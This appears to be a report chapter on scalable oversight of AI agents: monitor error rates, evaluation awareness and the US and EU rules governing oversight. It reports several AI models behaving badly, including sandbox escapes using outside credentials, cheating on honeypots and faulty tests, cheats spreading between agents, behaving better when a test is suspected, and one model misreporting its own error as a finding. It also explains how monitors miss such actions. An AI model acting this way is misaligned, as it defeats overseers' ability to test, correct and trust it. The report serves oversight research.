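A company that expects its models to keep improving also needs to know how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, a model trying to defeat it. They rate both with Elo scores, a system that comes from chess:

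P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's Elo − Guard's Elo) / 400))

Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

Each model gets separate scores as Guard and as Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these scores with the model's general Elo rating, which comes from a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off when there is nothing left to learn. The slopes of the rising parts show whether general progress favours the overseer or its opponent.

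| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Guard's estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer through discussion and voting | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault inserted into a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
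| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but it is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other games, a Guard that chose at random would almost never win. Backdoor Code is the game most like the engineer's review. More capable Houdinis did better at it because they produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

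These percentages are extrapolated to a gap of 400 general Elo points, but the strongest and weakest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart. The researchers also told the models to act as adversaries, and people would have found many of the backdoors obvious. The differences between the games are more useful than the percentages.

A single measure of the gap can also be misleading. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the debater's success rate on programming problems was about 9 percentage points higher than the judge's, both in the pair where debate helped and in one where it did not.

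### Nesting several overseers

The success rates in the table already include the benefit of nesting, in which a trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger, and that model then oversees the next. Each overseer faces a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

overall success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final model's general ability is 800 Elo points above the first overseer's, and that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Suppose also that the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability.

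- With one step, the overseer is 800 points behind in general ability and 400 behind in the game. It succeeds 9% of the time.
- With two steps of 400 points, each contest is even. Both succeed 25% of the time.
- With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 200 points ahead in the game and wins 76% of the time. All four succeed 33% of the time.

A fifth step would lower the success rate slightly, because the easier contests would no longer offset the need to win one more. If the game did not favour the overseer at all, one step would succeed 1% of the time and two steps 0.8%. Nesting therefore does not fix a task that favours the model over an equally capable overseer.

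Engels and colleagues chose the best number of steps for each game, and success at a 400-point gap was still below 14% in three of the four games. Their calculation also multiplies the steps' success probabilities as if the steps were independent. In practice, if an overseer wrongly passes a model, the next step may have an untrustworthy overseer, which could make later errors more likely.

### Misses and false alarms in a day's work

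Even an accurate monitor can produce an unmanageable number of alerts when harmful actions are rare. At a hypothetical company, agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The company's monitor misses 10% of the harmful actions and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Actions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |
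| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,009 | about 998,991 |

Only about one alert in 112 is real. If a person spends five minutes on each, the alerts take 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people.

Lowering the miss rate hardly changes this, since a monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would still produce 1,010 alerts. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave 109 alerts, which would take about nine hours to review. A company can usually reduce false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold, but the monitor will then tend to miss more harmful actions. The company could also put a second, more careful AI reviewer between the monitor and the staff, as OpenAI does, although that reviewer can also dismiss real alerts.

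Reviewers' errors also matter. Reviewers who see more than a hundred false alarms for each real one may start dismissing alerts too quickly. If they wrongly dismissed three of the nine real alerts, the monitor and reviewers together would miss four of the ten harmful actions, although the monitor's measured miss rate would still be 10%.

### What a test without misses proves

Suppose the company plants 300 harmful actions in its agents' work and the monitor catches every one. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it is m, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is

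(1 − m)³⁰⁰

A monitor with a miss rate m of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. One with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to pass, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than about 1%. In the invented example, a 1% miss rate would still mean one missed harmful action every ten days.

When a test of at least a few dozen trials has no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. One miss in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

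The trials also have to be independent. If the company plants the same extra account in 300 different access lists, the monitor may catch all of them for the same reason, and the company will learn little about whether it catches other kinds of harm. Auditing games use varied cases, but very few of them. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught all three saboteurs, but even if those were a random sample of possible saboteurs, the result would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

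### Combining two monitors

A second monitor can catch some of what the first one misses. If an alert from either is enough to start a review, then

joint miss rate = first monitor's miss rate × share of those misses that the second also misses

Suppose there are 10 harmful actions a day and two monitors each miss 10% of them. If the monitors' errors are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first missed, so both miss 1% of harmful actions, or about 36 a year. If the second misses half of what the first missed, both miss 5%, or about 180 a year. There is evidence that AI models share errors, so a company should not assume that its monitors' errors are independent.

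The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions and they rarely flag the same ones, staff will have to review about 2,000 alerts a day instead of 1,000. The company could require both monitors to agree before anyone investigates, which would remove most of the false alarms. But it would miss every harmful action that either monitor missed, which is 19% of harmful actions if the monitors' errors are independent.

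Some oversight methods don't rely on overseers making independent errors. Overman and Bayati's method adjusts to the harm it observes after each action, so its limit on average harm can hold even if the overseers overlook the same flaws. A company that can't observe harm as reliably has to run both monitors on the same planted actions to measure how often they miss the same ones. This takes a large test, because only the actions the first monitor misses provide information about this overlap. If it misses 10% of 300 planted actions, that leaves about 30.

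## Why test results may not hold for frontier models

A company that plants 300 harmful actions in its agents' work learns how many of them its monitor misses. The result may not apply to next year's models, because they will do harder work with less human involvement and may recognise the test.

### Work without an answer key

Researchers need known answers to score an oversight method, but the work that most needs oversight, such as the 6,000-line change, has none. A method tuned to score well on problems with known answers may not help with that work. For example, one method that Anthropic's agents developed brought no significant improvement in the company's production training.

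Models also tend to do better on work that is easy to check. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, and models were stronger at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Comparing its report with the recorded results would not have been enough to reveal the error.

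Expert opinion can replace an answer key, but experts disagree. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the firm SemiAnalysis criticized GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, because human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a sample of its cases. If these were pass-or-fail verdicts, and the experts were equally accurate and made independent errors, each expert would be right about 82% of the time. An overseer that was always right would then be marked wrong in about 18% of cases when graded against one expert, and it could get a perfect score only by copying that expert's mistakes.

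People can find some faults in a model's work without knowing the right answer. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models 15 open scientific problems, and GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 resulting papers. Astra failed 114 of them on scientific honesty, mostly because they described steps the models had not carried out. Some also gave figures that contradicted the models' own logs. A person can catch both faults by checking the logs. Scientific quality was harder to judge, and human scientists agreed with Astra's verdicts on it in only about two thirds of cases.

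Running an agent's work also helps reviewers check it. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a 12-week study of 936 AI research agents, in which executing the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers missed when they read only the text. The engineer can similarly confirm that the agent ran the tests its summary mentions, but still has to judge whether those were the right ones.

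Anthropic's more ambitious idea is to develop weak-to-strong methods on tasks with clear scores, then use them to train models to evaluate "fuzzier" work, such as planning research. The methods would have to carry over from one kind of task to another, but the agents' best method worked only half as well on code as on mathematics.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Test results are less reliable if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

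Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested, so Anthropic also looks for signs of suspicion in their internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each conversation from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

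cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 43% of tests, the measured rate is

(1 − 0.43) × 2% = 1.14%

which is a little over half the true rate. If it suspects 95% of tests, the measured rate is 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate. An average across all tests may also hide the worst problem, because the most serious scenarios are often the least believable. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model voiced clear suspicion mainly in extreme scenarios, such as one in which it learns that a misaligned AI has stolen it, and in scenarios that hinted at a test.

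UK AISI reports that experts disagree over whether honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence about its real tendencies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) offers some evidence for the sceptics. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one honeypot. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

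Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring, the model exploited them. peralice's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, a company that looked only at honeypots would think cheating had fallen by two thirds when it had hardly changed. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative, and the comparison with ordinary work rests on one task.

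Honeypots still have some value, because a model that cheats in one has shown that it will cheat under some conditions. Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs even with the extra line. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test. An opportunity to cheat can also distort measures of ability. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動*, a Japanese news item, describes a mental arithmetic test in which Fable 5.2 could cheat in some runs by using a tool as a calculator. It rarely did, but it gave up within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs with the tool and 6 of 19 without it.

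The same uncertainty affects one of Anthropic's most encouraging results. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Much of this drop is probably real improvement, but it is unclear how much.

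A company could run the same tests while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. If the suppression changes nothing else, comparing misconduct with and without it would give a rough estimate of the effect cheema asks about, which is how much this awareness affects misconduct.

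Anthropic also uses evidence from outside its staged tests, including monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts. Unplanned events can matter more than the tests, monitoring or reviews. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

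### Overseers that make the same mistakes

An AI judge that relies on its own knowledge will tend to approve an answer if it would have made the same mistake itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often this is likely to happen. Their measure of similarity starts from the fact that two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated:

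similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree 82% of the time (81% both right, 1% both wrong). If they instead agree 94% of the time, the similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.67. Both are then wrong on 7% of questions, so the second model repeats 70% of the first one's mistakes and is a poor check on it. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives each answer, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

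Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate by 10 percentage points. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

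These models are now old, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. They also say they have shown only a correlation. A later experiment comes closer to showing a cause. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises work by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, models trained to interpret another model's internal activity. Fornasiere's team built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other fixation but often missed its own. The pattern also appeared in 20 models trained to keep a secret word.

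*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that current models also preferred their own output to better human work in Epoch AI's research tasks. An AI reviewer might therefore reject a senior engineer's correction and keep the agent's original code.

The Carnegie Mellon test has the same weakness, because GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers as well as its competitors'. Of the 21 papers it passed for honesty, 11 were its own and six came from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Astra may have written the most honest papers, but this design cannot rule out favouritism.

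A company can choose an overseer whose mistakes differ from those of the model it oversees. Goel and colleagues found that in weak-to-strong training, students also improved more when their supervisors were less similar to them. But if the most capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, a monitor from another developer will be less independent than it appears. Checks that don't rely on a model's judgment, such as running the code, avoid this problem for the faults they can detect.

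### AI in research and in its oversight

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a post that September, the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The second figure relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it may reflect a preference by those models for their own work.

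If one model writes the code, the tests and the monitor's instructions, a single blind spot can affect all three. Suppose the model tends to overlook accounts that reach the live system through a release script. It may then write a change with that fault, leave such cases out of the planted actions, and fail to mention them in the monitor's instructions. The monitor would still get a good score because the planted actions don't test for the fault.

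The pace of research adds to the difficulty. According to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November that AI makes research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. If safety staff work at the same speed as before, each advance gets about half as much of their time. Zvi also quotes Anthropic's filing, in which the company says it has in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

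AI has not taken over the whole process, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot. In the study of 936 research agents, 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of human papers. People therefore still choose much of the direction. But a researcher who chose the direction may not have checked the experiments, so errors like GPT-6 Astra's mistaken finding at Epoch AI could go unnoticed.

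Anthropic says automated researchers need evaluations they cannot tamper with, and people who inspect their methods as well as their results. It expects evaluation, rather than new ideas, to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, and warns that models may eventually produce an "alien science" that people can't readily verify. Some researchers have begun to study how automated research projects fail. For example, *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes how the alignment team at Arcadia Impact analyses the logs of its own automated research. A company could also have people, or at least a different model, write the cases it uses to test its monitors.

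### More output than people can review

Anthropic also says in its filing that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If they tried to read all of it in the same number of review hours, they could spend only about a forty-fifth as much time on each line. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output only tripled, yet people still ended up reviewing a smaller share of the changes.

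Large teams of agents make the mismatch far greater. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed the code around the clock for eight days. If only 100 of them were active at any time, they did 19,200 hours of work. A person who spent five minutes reviewing each hour of that work would need 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks. The system booted on a laptop, which is good evidence that much of the code works but little evidence that it is free of hidden security flaws.

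Reviewers can't just skim AI output, because work that looks nearly finished may still need careful correction. Hong and colleagues say that every output in their October tests would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it, and that a person still has to find and fix each mistake. They had dropped basic charts from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. People can review less in such cases, where a bad result is easy to see and does little harm.

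For everything else, a company can have people read a random sample. Suppose they read 2% of all changes and always recognise a fault when they see it. If the same fault appears in 200 changes, the chance that they find it at least once is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If a problem appears in only one change, sampling has a 2% chance of catching it. Sampling is therefore an easy way to discover that agents repeatedly do something wrong, but it would probably miss a single extra account on the access list. The company would need another way to find that, such as having a person review every change that affects access.

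### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies mostly test models one at a time, but agents that work in teams read and copy each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on what happens when one of them cheats. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to work around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

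In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it passed the visible tests. The results below are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and come from several experiments, so small differences between the results mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
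|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, which made it an excellent monitor by the usual measure. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading while other agents could still read it.

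Vaid considers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and the record shows agents a way to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. Both probably contribute. A single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat without having seen any cheat, and many agents copied cheats that the record labelled as rejected.

Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When faults spread from agent to agent like this, a company cannot predict how a thousand agents will behave together by testing them separately.

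The effect of seeing an accepted cheat did not always last. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen one cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which a different Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the models may rank differently elsewhere. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. These conditions make it hard to say how often such outbreaks would start in a real company.

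Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and warning the team before accepting it. Timing matters because one warning cut cheating sharply when the cheat had no label, but most agents ignored it once the system had accepted the cheat. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

### Does training for oversight carry over?

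The experts UK AISI interviewed disagree about whether a model trained to support its own oversight, for instance by confessing when it breaks a rule, will still do so in real use.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. The sharp fall in sandbox escapes suggests that training can change how Claude behaves in situations where it used to misbehave, and Vaid thinks that differences in alignment training may partly explain why Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. In Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But in peralice's honeypot, one line about a benchmark changed Fable 5.2's rate of cheating by a factor of nearly five.

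All of these results come from tests, so at best they show that good behaviour carries over from training to a test. To learn whether it carries over to real use, a company has to monitor real work, which is getting harder as models write down less of their reasoning. For example, a company that has trained its agents to admit when they break a rule could have experts examine a random sample of real sessions and check whether agents admit violations as often there as in training. If one session in a thousand contains a violation, the experts would have to examine 10,000 sessions to find about ten, and they would still miss any violation that left no trace they could recognise.

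## What laws and public commitments require

The main laws and public commitments in force in December 2026 mostly require a company to have a process for managing risk, to report on that process and, in some cases, to undergo a check by outsiders. None would require it to have experts examine 10,000 sessions or to keep its monitors' miss rate below a particular figure. The company chooses its oversight methods and largely decides how well they have to work.

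| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires on oversight | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee | No one directly |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | A published framework that covers models circumventing oversight | California's Attorney General |
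| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable models; the Code binds only those that sign | Risk assessment and mitigation, with clearly assigned responsibilities | The European Commission |
| Proposed industry standards body | Undecided | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Undecided |

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI, and that the accord followed reports from three of the companies that models under test had reached outside systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls:

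1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
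3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

At the engineer's company, the first layer would include a monitor that reads the coding agents' reasoning. The internal team might plant edits to access lists in the agents' work and count how many the monitor catches. The auditor could repeat the test with its own edits, and the board committee would see both results.

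However, the accord doesn't require anyone to run such a test. The internal team and the auditor only have to judge whether the controls operate as intended, and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If the monitor runs after every session and alerts the right people, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended even if it misses half of all harmful actions.

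On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and set dates for some of these steps. (The White House's list of companies has SpaceX in xAI's place.) CNA (2026) reports the dates, partly in the White House's own words:

| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment in critical areas | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
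| Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim" |

CNA says the companies "agreed", while the White House uses "committed" and "will aim". Only the committee meeting is an aim, so a company whose committee first met in March would have missed a target without breaking a commitment. This is a weak point because the committee is supposed to make sure that problems get fixed. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to check against, which is slightly awkward. The phrase "internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own.

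### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is binding and took effect in 2026 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

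Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

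The framework also has to cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents "oversight mechanisms". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework must set out the company's risk assessments and safeguards, and why the company thinks they are adequate, before the company uses a model extensively in-house. This part of the law is closest to the engineer's problem, since an agent that adds its own account to get around a permission check is circumventing an oversight mechanism. However, SB 53 sets no level of performance for the company's monitors.

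The law also requires the company to:

- publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
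- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers and violations, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

The summaries on internal use are confidential. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical incidents, but the report can include only anonymised and aggregated information.

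Suppose the company merges the 6,000-line change and then discovers that the agent deliberately left the extra account out of its summary. SB 53 treats a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if the model does it to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". An account with access to customer records would probably not meet that last condition, though one that let the agent switch off its own monitoring might. If the agent had added the account openly, this definition would not apply, because the agent would have deceived no one. Loss of control of a model is also a critical safety incident, but only if it causes death or injury. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company with a poor monitor will have fewer incidents to report.

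Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. A company can commit a violation by breaking its own framework, so its voluntary promises become enforceable. If the framework says that a monitor reviews every internal coding session, the company risks a penalty when sessions go unreviewed. That risk also gives its lawyers a reason to choose weaker wording, such as "we aim to review."

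The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company whose monitor caught all 300 planted actions might announce that the monitor rarely misses anything. If that claim turned out to be false for real work, the company would probably not have broken this rule.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments for internal use from the public disclosure requirements.

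ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is insufficient, though it acknowledges that the law holds developers to their own commitments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the approach as a first step. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification looks limited so far, because the state receives summaries that the companies write, and SB 53 itself gives no agency the power to inspect a monitoring system.

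Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes two laws from September, SB 813 and AB 1405. The state is due to open a register of AI auditors in 2027, and registration becomes compulsory in 2029 for anyone who audits compliance with state law. Auditors can also apply for a state credential. No company has to hire an auditor, but if someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider the fact that the company had an audit under SB 813.

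In November, a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that the state go much further by setting baseline standards, requiring independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gaining the power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills based on these recommendations.

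New York and Illinois have passed similar transparency laws. SB 53 itself gives way wherever federal law overrides it.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more information than California's SB 53 does. It requires companies to make similar disclosures directly to regulators, according to the law firm DWT's summary of SB 53, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

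The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter includes loss of control among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess. It mentions making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent as an example of an emerging safeguard, but does not require it. The Code is more specific about who inside the company should be responsible for systemic risk:

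| Responsibility | Who can hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
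| Giving assurance that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside assessors where appropriate |

A company that follows this pattern is presumed to meet the Code's requirement, but it can divide the work differently if that suits its structure. The main protection is the separation between executives. If a coding agent keeps getting around permission checks, the head of research has to deal with the problem but also has a strong interest in keeping the agent at work. A chief risk officer with no product to launch can more easily say that the problem remains. The accord has no equivalent rule for executives and relies on its internal team, auditor and board committee.

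Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement could matter a great deal for monitoring, which takes a lot of computing power.

The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on these models through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 would be about 0.01% of a similar company's revenue, although California can seek a separate penalty for each violation.

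### A standards body for frontier AI

Three of the accord's signatories are planning an organisation that could supply some of the standards the accord lacks. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported later that month that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

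The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA works under government supervision and can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, but the September reports did not describe how the new authority would enforce its standards.

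Industry leaders had originally wanted the government involved. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body backed by Washington and funded by the AI companies. Companies would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass its tests before companies could deploy them in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

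*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese article based on The Information's report, reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

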